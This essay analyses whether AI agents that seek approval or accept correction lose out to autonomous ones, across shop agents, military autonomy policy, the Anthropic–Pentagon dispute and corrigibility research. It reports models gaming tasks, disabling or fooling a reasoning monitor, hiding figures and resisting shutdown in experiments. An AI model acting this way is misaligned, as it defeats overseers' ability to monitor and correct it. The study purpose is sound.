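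Buyers face the same problem without METR's records. Suppose the kitchenware shop's owner tells an agent to reduce complaints about late deliveries, and it promises later dates or closes complaints without reading them. If she compares agents only on the number of complaints, the one that closes them unread will look best. An agent that asked before departing from normal practice would serve her better but score worse. METR adds that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the difference between agents may come from how people phrase the task.

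### Evidence from human firms

Companies face a similar choice about how much managers may decide without asking head office. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) covers firms in ten wealthy countries and factories in the United States. It measures delegation partly by how much a plant manager could invest without prior approval. In the industries that the Great Recession hit hardest, firms that had delegated more before the crisis outperformed more centralised firms.

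The researchers attribute the advantage of firms that delegate to local knowledge, which they say becomes more valuable when conditions change quickly, because head office learns too late what is happening at the plant. They expect delegation to do harm in many other settings. The firms also chose their own structures, so the advantage could partly reflect other differences between them, although the researchers tested several alternative explanations.

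The comparison with AI agents holds only when the agent knows more than its principal about the decision. An agent that tracks hundreds of suppliers' prices by the minute resembles the plant manager, but one that doesn't know which hobs the shop's customers own is closer to head office and should ask. The decentralised managers' employers could still overrule, move or dismiss them, so the study is evidence for fewer check-ins but not for agents that resist correction.

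### When a limit on authority helps

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede. An agent's instructions may forbid it to concede past a certain point. If the other side knows this, and knows that nobody can change the instructions in time, it must accept that point or lose the deal.

Suppose a shop owner's agent is buying 600 frying pans from a wholesaler who would accept as little as £9 each, and the owner would pay up to £14. If the agent may agree to any price, the two might settle in the middle, at £11.50. If the owner has capped the price at £10 and the wholesaler knows she can't be reached until the offer ends, the wholesaler does better to accept £10 than to sell nothing, and the cap saves the owner £900. But if the wholesaler's minimum is £11, the cap blocks a purchase that would have been worth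 up to £1,800 to the owner.

The wholesaler also has to believe in the limit. If the owner usually answers within a minute, the wholesaler will tell the agent to ask her. A slow principal can therefore be an advantage in this kind of bargaining, although in most other work the delay is only a disadvantage. A limit also fails if whoever can lift it gives way. Claudius told one member of staff that a decision would need approval from its chief executive, Cash, but Cash granted about eight in nine requests for leniency.

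Fixed limits may be particularly useful for language models, because Anthropic suspects that training its shopkeepers to be helpful made them behave like friends who wanted to be nice. A price floor that neither Claudius nor Cash could waive would have protected the shop from both of them without requiring check-ins, but it would also have blocked the occasional discount that was good for business.

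### What would count as a clean test

A clean test would give the same model the same business and change only its mandate. None of the experiments described here does that, though some do part of it. Pu and colleagues varied whether the same model could ask questions, but it faced no penalty for waiting, and Anthropic's auto mode figures compare customers who chose their own settings. TechRepublic describes the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI models manage other AI models. Adding a clear instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst behaviour in the models tested. The instruction changes only one part of the mandate, but the reported result is about the managers' conduct, not how much work they got done.

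An experiment could compare three versions of an agent running the Vending-Bench business. The first would act freely, as the agent does now. The second would have to ask before using a new supplier or spending above a limit, and would wait a realistic time for an answer from a reviewer who makes mistakes at a known rate. The third would never have to ask but would occasionally be ordered to stop or change course, so that the effect of asking on earnings could be separated from the effect of accepting correction. The final score should subtract the cost of the reviewer's time, unpaid refunds and a realistic penalty for fraud and price-fixing.

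Five runs of each version would be too few. GPT-5.6 Sol's average balance is $9,619, plus or minus $1,338. Detecting a 10% difference in earnings would take about 30 runs of each version if that margin is the standard deviation between runs, or about 150 if it is the standard error of the average. An order for a vending machine can usually wait until morning for approval, so the test would underestimate the earnings an agent loses by waiting for approval in a faster market. The researchers would need to repeat it in a business where prices change by the minute.

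## Do weapons that need no human approval have the advantage in war?

The argument for letting a machine decide is stronger in war than in business, because a weapon that waits too long for approval may lose its target or get its crew killed, while a shop owner who answers her agent slowly may lose a sale. Military writers describe human control by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it.

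| Position | Who decides on each attack | Closest Pentagon category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person chooses the target and the weapon attacks nothing else | Semi-autonomous | A drone whose pilot picks a target and lets software steer the last few hundred metres |
| On the loop | The weapon chooses and attacks while a person watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | A Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode |
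| Out of the loop | The weapon chooses and attacks, and nobody steps in | Autonomous | Israel's Harpy drone, which could hunt enemy radars from the early 1990s |

A weapon with a person in the loop needs that person's approval before it attacks. A weapon with a person on the loop can attack without approval, but the person can still correct it. When people are out of the loop, they control the weapon only by choosing when, where and against what to launch it.

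Militaries sometimes keep more human control than the technology requires. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Its maker, Anduril, said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

The military case for giving up human approval is that people may decide too slowly, or may be unable to communicate with the weapon because an enemy is jamming the radio link or the distance is too great.

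### Decisions in seconds

Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second it arrives in 28. If several of the faster missiles arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to judge each one, she can judge only two before the rest hit. Adding up the waiting time, as one would for a restocking order, understates the harm of this delay because approval is useless after the missile hits.

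Navies and armies let some defensive weapons fire by themselves. The Phalanx gun on many warships can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without a separate order, and Patriot, the main American ground-based air-defence system, has an automatic mode. These weapons have an easier job than most because they guard a known place against fast objects heading towards it. Their crews are also close enough to switch them off.

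The Patriot missile system's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best-known test. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Two of those 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

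A person approved the shot at the Tornado. The system had classified the jet as a missile diving on the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators blamed several factors, including overly broad classification rules, the crew's training and a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that in the F/A-18 case an officer ordered the launchers made ready, expecting to decide later whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired at once.

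The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile. A classifier that mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile would have produced about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. A reviewer can catch those errors only if she has information that the machine lacks, for example from calling the air controllers. A crew member who has a minute and sees only the machine's label can do little more than accept it.

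Automatic fire is clearly an advantage when missiles arrive faster than people can judge them. But for most of the 2003 campaign no missiles were arriving, so a crew that kept its launchers on hold until a ballistic missile appeared would have lost little protection.

### Lost radio links

Many drones in Ukraine are slow enough that losing the radio link is a bigger problem than reaction time. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its video feed, and the drone is lost if jamming cuts the signal. The link also tends to fail as the drone descends towards its target, because hills and buildings block the signal. One remedy is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target and software steers the drone the rest of the way.

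In a 2025 study for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs 5 to 10 hand-flown drones per hit but fewer than two self-guiding ones, so terminal guidance would save money even if it doubled the price of each drone.

Bondar relied heavily on interviews with Ukrainians who build, buy and use the drones, rather than on a controlled trial, and some of them have a commercial interest in good results. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, gave a different baseline in 2025, reporting that 20–40% of Ukrainian attack drones reached their targets, depending on the pilot and the stretch of front. Depending on which figures are right, terminal guidance could multiply the hit rate by anything from less than two to eight. The software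 may also do worse against camouflage, decoys or bad weather than in the attacks its developers recall.

Even the largest estimate reflects a gain from automating the pilot's steering, so it is not evidence for removing human approval. If a drone flies at 25 metres per second and its pilot locks on from 500 metres, the software steers for 20 seconds towards a target that a person has just chosen. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, similarly combined human target selection with automated steering. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand, while the drones could correct their flight paths and detonate after losing the signal.

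Armies can also beat jamming without giving up human control. Both Russia and Ukraine fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The pilot can see the target and break off the attack until the last moment. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range, so it won't replace radio everywhere. Still, a fair test of autonomous drones would compare them with the best drones a person can control, which may not use radio.

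There is much less evidence on weapons that choose their own targets. Ukrainian intelligence said in 2025 that Russia was using the V2U, a drone that reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets by itself. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya without a data link to its operators, but its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously. Neither account includes the weapon's hit rate or how often it struck the wrong target.

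An agent in a shop can act without asking permission and still obey an order to stop, because its owner can always reach it. A drone beyond radio range can't ask permission or receive an order to stop, so people can control it only through limits set before launch, such as an area it may not leave and a time after which it must return or disarm.

### AI pilots

Air combat seems to suit machines, since a computer reacts faster than a pilot and doesn't black out in tight turns. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pitted a program written by Heron Systems against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The program won all five rounds. However, it knew its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor provides, and it won partly with head-on gun attacks that US training rules forbid because they risk a collision.

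DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. They flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023, including in close mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A didn't have to take over during the dogfights. When officials announced the trials in 2024, they declined to say who won. The public record shows that an AI pilot can fight safely under test conditions, but not whether it fights better than a human.

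An AI can also fly an aircraft while a person decides whether to fire. In 2025, the German company Helsing had its AI fly a Saab Gripen through long-range mock combat and tell the human pilot when to shoot. This keeps most of the machine's speed, because the AI makes the constant decisions needed for manoeuvring and the pilot makes only the decision to fire.

### What American policy requires

American policy has never required a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the Pentagon's rules did not use that phrase or ban autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats told the UN in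 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some weapons, including human-supervised ones that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or check in with an operator for further input.

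It is hard to tell how much the reviews restrain anyone. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews of particular weapons, a spokesperson refused to comment. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones, and asked the Pentagon to limit waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

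The Trump administration has put more weight on speed. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gave no estimate of either risk. Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He also ordered officials to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release and to add "any lawful use" terms to contracts for AI services within 180 days.

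Hegseth's argument is mostly about how quickly the military learns and adopts new technology. He wanted officials to measure "cycle time and adoption rates", and one of his seven flagship projects would develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. An army could update its models every month and still have a person approve each strike, so the case for fast adoption does not show whether requiring approval is too great a disadvantage. Testing matters to both, however. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, but commanders need test results to know which decisions they can leave to a machine.

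In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The order defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. A weapon with a person on the loop can meet that definition without needing human approval. The update was due in early September, but in November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still described the rule in terms of "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*.

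Practice may fall short of either standard. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, and people can't correct a system that no one monitors. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The 10 projects can't represent all 300, and some were at an early stage.

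The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed firmer rules in a draft defence bill (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that returns the system to manual control. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version is looser. The Senate bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the committee evidently thinks that a weapon can remain under control without approval for each attack.

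The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army aims to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous "fires" (weapons such as artillery and rockets) by fiscal year 2028. A December memo set milestones for establishing the command by October 2027, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes doubtful support for it in Congress.

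### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy conflicted with Anthropic's terms for Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState that quotes the court's opinion. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

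Anthropic considered both uses unsafe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon replied that a military must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose and can't let a private vendor decide how it operates. Officials also doubted that they could depend on Claude during a mission, and their doubts grew after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

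On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from dealing with it. The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation under one law was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had used it to punish Anthropic for its public statements.

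The government won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers products that someone could "manipulate" to change how they work. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, while saying it had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

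Constantin (2026) reported on 14 October, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Pentagon still excludes Anthropic and uses models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Michael said it wasn't hard to stop using Claude.

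The court cases were about who gets to limit Claude, and neither court decided whether it could run a weapon safely. A commander sees a model that refuses a lawful order in the middle of an operation as resisting correction, while the vendor sees the refusal as part of the mandate it agreed to sell. Trump's June order favors the commander's position. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That gives the model a single principal, but it also removes one party that might have stopped a mistaken use. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over its limits, which is evidence about which vendors a military will choose but not about which weapons win battles.

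### Other militaries and the treaty talks

Japan took a different position from the United States when it published new rules for its forces on 27 November 2026. UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces* reports that the defence ministry does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate outside human control. This wording could still allow a weapon that acts without human approval, as long as a person can stop it.

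In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China defined lethal autonomous weapons narrowly. One of the basic features it listed was that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started, so a drone that chose its own targets all day but obeyed a recall would not count. A ban based on that definition would permit most of the weapons that worry the ban's supporters, though it would still prohibit weapons that cannot be stopped, which no commander should want. In November 2024, the presidents of China and the United States affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

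The main treaty talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Governments began discussing the issue there more than a decade ago and set up a formal group of experts in 2016. The group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Its report was due at the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations.

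These efforts had produced no binding treaty by July 2026, when Just Security attributed the delay partly to disagreement about definitions. Drone warfare has also made agreement harder, because states now have more to give up. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to one estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Human pilots or operators still chose the targets for most of those drones, so the figure doesn't show how much autonomy contributed.

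### Mistakes, escalation and recall

Mistaken identity is the most familiar danger, but people also misidentify targets. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they took for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. In February 2026, the United States struck a girls' school in Iran that it had mistaken for a military target, killing more than 100 people, including dozens of children. Hindustan Times reported that an AI targeting system was part of the planning. The government hasn't released the findings of its investigation, so nobody outside it can say whether the error came from the software, old intelligence or the people who approved the strike.

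Autonomy can spread one error across many weapons. A tired pilot might misidentify one vehicle, but a fault in the recognition software of 500 drones can lead all of them to attack the same kind of wrong target before anyone has seen the first result. Human supervisors who can intervene can limit the damage only if strikes come slowly enough for them to notice a pattern, and slowing the strikes gives up some of the speed advantage.

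Speed can also start fights that neither side intended. If two automated defences each treat the other's reaction as an attack, they may exchange fire before either government knows about it. In a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, ran for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a future confrontation in East Asia. A wargame's outcome depends on its scenario and players, so this one illustrates how escalation could happen, but not how often it would. By contrast, when Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he expected a real attack to be much larger.

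Commanders benefit from weapons that stop on command, because plans change, friendly troops move into the target area, and governments agree to ceasefires. A general who can't call off his drones can't promise the other side that the attack will end, which makes it harder to bargain for anything in return. Schelling described how a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede, but that doesn't help a general whose bargaining depends on the other side believing he can stop.

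### Initiative within orders

Armies have long wanted subordinates who act without asking and still obey. Their approach is mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice. A commander states the purpose of an operation, leaves the method to subordinates, and expects them to depart from the plan when it no longer serves that purpose. The US Army's manual on the subject calls this "disciplined initiative". Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that a division can cross at noon. If the bridge collapses at ten and her radio is dead, she looks for another crossing, but she withdraws if the radio comes back and her commander tells her to.

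The captain rarely asks for approval and accepts correction, so people, at least, can do both. This depends on principles listed in the US Army's manual, including competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the goal. Officers develop these over years of training together, and commanders learn whose judgement to rely on. Software can follow a written limit more exactly than a tired captain, but it is much harder to know how software will interpret a purpose in a situation its developers never tested.

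Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks, and by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. A captain who knew that the purpose was to stop an attack on a village might pursue the tanks heading for it and ignore those retreating towards a hospital. A swarm told only to destroy the formation has no basis for that distinction.

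A commander can compensate with tighter orders. She could tell the swarm to search within two kilometres of the formation's last position for ten minutes, attack only tanks, and return if it finds none. The swarm would then need no radio link during the attack, and she would know where and when she would regain control. By deferring to these limits, the swarm would miss tanks that had gone three kilometres, but it would likely miss far more if a person had to approve each attack over a jammed link.

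Soldiers under mission command must also refuse plainly unlawful orders, and an AI system could do the same under "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic's limits went further by ruling out uses that American law may permit, whereas no army gives its captains the right to refuse lawful orders. But a captain can tell her commander that her company isn't trained for a task, and Amodei said something similar about Claude and autonomous weapons. Armies check such claims in exercises. They could also test obedience there by sending recall orders at random moments and recording how many drones turn back, how long they take, and what those that never received the order do when their time runs out.

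## Does accepting correction make an agent weaker in itself?

An agent that never asks permission, but stops when told to, avoids nearly all the waiting that check-ins cause. It could still be weaker than a rival that resists correction, because its designers may have to weaken its pursuit of its goal to make it accept a new one, and because its principal may overrule it when it is right. Researchers have studied the first problem with mathematics and small experiments. The effect of mistaken corrections over decades is still a matter of argument.

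### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid having that goal changed, which is why Soares and colleagues found correctable agents so hard to design. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a recipe for turning nearly any goal into one that accepts correction. It has four steps:

1. The designer gives the agent a free way to refuse. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any correction that arrives while it acts. Because refusing costs nothing, the agent has no reason to spend effort on blocking corrections by other means.
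2. A predictor, usually part of the same model, estimates how much the original goal would achieve, now and later, if the agent took a given action, refused any correction and kept pursuing that goal.
3. That prediction becomes the agent's reward for the action, whether or not the agent refuses. The agent receives the reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, and it cares about no later reward.
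4. The agent gets a small bonus, δ, for choosing to accept corrections.

The reward for an action a in situation s is Q(s, a, refuse), plus δ if the agent accepts, where Q is the predictor's estimate from the second step.

Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent can either order stock immediately or first hide a bad month's figures so that the owner has less reason to change the agent's goal. The table gives invented values for each choice, with δ set to 1.

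| Choice | Value to the original profit goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Order now, refuse corrections | 100 | 100 |
| Order now, accept corrections | 60 | 101 |
| Hide the figures, refuse corrections | 95 | 95 |
| Hide the figures, accept corrections | 95 | 96 |

With the original goal, the agent orders now and refuses corrections. If the owner only removed its ability to refuse, it would hide the figures, because 95 is more than 60. After the transformation, its best choice is to order now and accept corrections. The bonus gives it no reason to provoke a correction, because it earns the bonus whether or not one arrives. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, but it still plans ahead because that reward is a forecast of long-run results.

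Hudson tested the recipe in two gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its target, and each tile shut it down 90% of the time. One tile stood for an authorised shutdown channel and the other for an unauthorised one, and a button could disable each. The agent was meant to disable only the unauthorised tile and accept shutdown from the other.

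The transformed agent accepted an authorised shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs when both tiles were active, and in 92% when only the authorised tile was. Both rates are about as high as possible, since the signal comes only 90% of the time. Agents trained in the ordinary way, or with an extra reward for shutting down, accepted in less than 10% of runs. Agents that could not refuse learned to press the button that disabled the authorised tile, in 63% of runs with both tiles active and 80% with only the authorised one. When no authorised shutdown could occur, the transformed agent reached its target every time.

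In the second gridworld, the agent earned points for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked an unripe fruit that someone was watching, it usually received a signal to switch to picking only ripe ones. The ordinary agent refused the change about 95% of the time. An agent that could not refuse mostly avoided the watched fruit, and where fruit was plentiful it collected a third less ripe fruit than the ordinary agent. The transformed agent accepted the change in 95 to 98% of tests. A large reward for being changed worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

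Correctability can reduce performance. The agents that couldn't refuse correction spent effort avoiding it and did less of their work. The transformed agents avoided this loss, but their worlds were small enough for training to explore thoroughly.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. Each model received 64 programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and the instructions told it to cheat. A second model monitored the first model's reasoning and would block its code if the reasoning revealed the plan. Without the transformed goal, models that could switch off the monitor did so in 73% of attempts on average. With it, they did so in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none.

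This result is weaker than it looks, because the instruction told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The drop may show little more than that models can follow such an instruction. The models also still cheated about 90% of the time. The transformation is supposed to preserve the original goal, and it does so even when that goal is bad.

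### What "without sacrificing performance" covers

*Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026) claims in its abstract that its method works for nearly any goal "without sacrificing performance". The theorem behind this claim compares an agent that has the original goal with one that has the transformed goal, scoring both by the original goal and only until the first correction. Before that correction, both agents take the same actions and get the same results. Afterwards, the transformed agent may do much worse by the original goal, which is what the principal intended when she corrected it.

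The theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whatever the agent's goal, which may not be true in markets. A wholesaler who knows that a shop's owner can overrule her agent may refuse the agent's terms and write to the owner instead. But customers may prefer to deal with an agent that somebody can stop. Hudson expects the difference in how others respond to favour the correctable agent, but offers no evidence from real dealings.

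The promise applies to an agent that has already learned its goal perfectly. Hudson acknowledges in the online essay *defining corrigible and useful goals* that reaching that point may take extra computation or data. The predictor has to learn what happens when the agent refuses a correction, so the agent must sometimes be able to refuse one during training. A reader objected that this could take so many attempts that it would be practical only in a simulation. Hudson replied that developers could start from a model that already understands the world well, and that any method of training a very capable agent has the same difficulty.

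Accepting correction may weaken an agent further if it creates other agents. Hudson extends the recipe to this case by letting the agent refuse corrections on behalf of its sub-agents too, and by penalising it for creating any that wouldn't accept correction. Hudson expects a slight loss of performance, since a correctable sub-agent may take more resources to build. The mathematics also assumes that the designer can list which actions create an uncorrectable agent, but nobody has a general definition of what counts as creating one.

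Another weak point, according to the essay, is the assumption that the agent judges an action only by what the action causes. If the agent also treated its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, the incentives might no longer work. Hudson thinks training will usually produce the kind of reasoning the method needs but knows of no reliable way to ensure it.

In theory, then, an agent can accept correction and lose almost nothing, apart from the effect of the corrections themselves. Hudson's next step would be to train a language model with the transformed reward. Until someone does that and compares the result with the same model trained normally, we won't know how much extra training it takes.

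### Five ranked aims

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks several aims instead of rewriting one. From most to least important, the agent should:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid steps that close off future options
5. do its task well, with a limit, B, on how much any result can count.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, one for each aim. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for violating a higher-priority aim. For example, if B is 1 and the mildest penalty for an irreversible step is half a point, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval then lowers the total by 20 points, while the task can raise it by at most 2.

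The limit on the task score is essential, because without it a large enough prize would outweigh any penalty. But it also makes the agent indifferent to some gains. Suppose the shop's agent reaches its limit at a profit of £10,000. It will score an order that makes £50,000 the same as one that makes £10,000. It will also prefer a certain £10,000 to an even chance of £50,000 or nothing, although the gamble is worth £25,000 on average. The owner could set the limit higher, but then ordinary differences in profit would barely affect the agent's score, and small errors in learning the other scores could hide those differences.

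A rival with no limit would take some gambles that Nayebi's agent declines. Few shops would be worse off without those gambles. In a contest where one huge success decides everything, though, the rival would lose most of them, but a few such rivals might end up far ahead.

The first aim weakens an agent much more. Nayebi proves that the best policy for this agent is to wait for approval whenever it can, so the design makes the agent correctable by requiring constant check-ins. An agent built this way would face every delay that an agent bound to defer to people would face. The proof therefore doesn't show how much accepting correction alone would weaken an agent.

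Nayebi extends the guarantee to tasks with many steps, but the published conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must be greater than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now, and S is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by B. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and S is always more than four times that weight, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward three steps away at less than a seven-hundredth of a reward now. Hudson's agent gives even less weight to future rewards, but its immediate reward includes a long-range forecast, while Nayebi's task score includes nothing equivalent.

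Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept correction perfectly and still do harm. For a single decision, the design guarantees that the person benefits on average if she switches the agent off whenever letting it act would be worse than stopping it. The testers who rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands from Claude Code were far from meeting that condition.

Nayebi calls the framework the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. An earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), described agents that met all five of the 2015 requirements and a sixth that the paper added. It also discusses a case in which an agent provably meets every requirement but is still less correctable than people would like. Nayebi's framework covers agents that see only part of their surroundings and create copies of themselves, but it is a mathematical result that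 Nayebi says is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Correctability as the only goal

Max Harms proposes giving an agent only one goal, which is to keep its principal able to understand, direct and correct it. This removes the conflict between correctability and the task. An agent with both as separate goals may sacrifice one for the other, so its designers have to get the balance exactly right. Harms also hopes that an agent whose goal is slightly off would help its principal find and fix what is wrong with it.

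An agent that aims to leave its principal in charge would still do useful work, because following her instructions is part of leaving her in charge. If a shop owner tells it to raise profit, it looks for cheaper suppliers and better prices because she asked, not because it cares about profit itself. It has no reason to hide a bad month, since that would leave her less able to correct it. Given a choice between two similar orders, it would pick the one she could cancel.

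The correctable agent doesn't have to ask the shop owner about every order. She could tell it to keep looking for ways to raise profit until she says otherwise, and it would then do most of what the autonomous agent does. The two would differ when the most profitable course is one she couldn't understand or undo. Suppose a supplier offers a 15% discount for a ten-year exclusive contract, or the agent could save money by replacing her stock records with a system she can't read. The autonomous agent would go ahead. The correctable agent would explain the consequences or choose something less profitable, and the shop would lose the difference unless she agreed to the more profitable option.

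The size of that loss would depend on how often the best strategies are hard for people to understand. It is probably small for a shop, but it could be large for a fund that trades on patterns nobody can explain. It also depends on how cautious the agent is, since an overly cautious one might send so many explanations that the owner would be back to answering messages all day.

Harms says the idea of an agent that cares only about serving its principal is untested. A plan for testing it begins with basic questions, such as whether a model should keep its picture of the principal in the running conversation, in a written description it reads each time, or in its trained parameters. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that practically nobody works on corrigibility full-time and that the field needs experiments. So nobody has measured how capable such an agent would be. A separate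 danger is that it would serve a malicious principal just as well as a good one.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Even if accepting correction barely weakens an agent on any one task, a small disadvantage could grow over a long contest. Paul Christiano examined that possibility in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). Suppose AI systems with goals nobody wants control 1% of the world's resources, while people control the other 99% with the help of AI that does what they want. He asks whether people can expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

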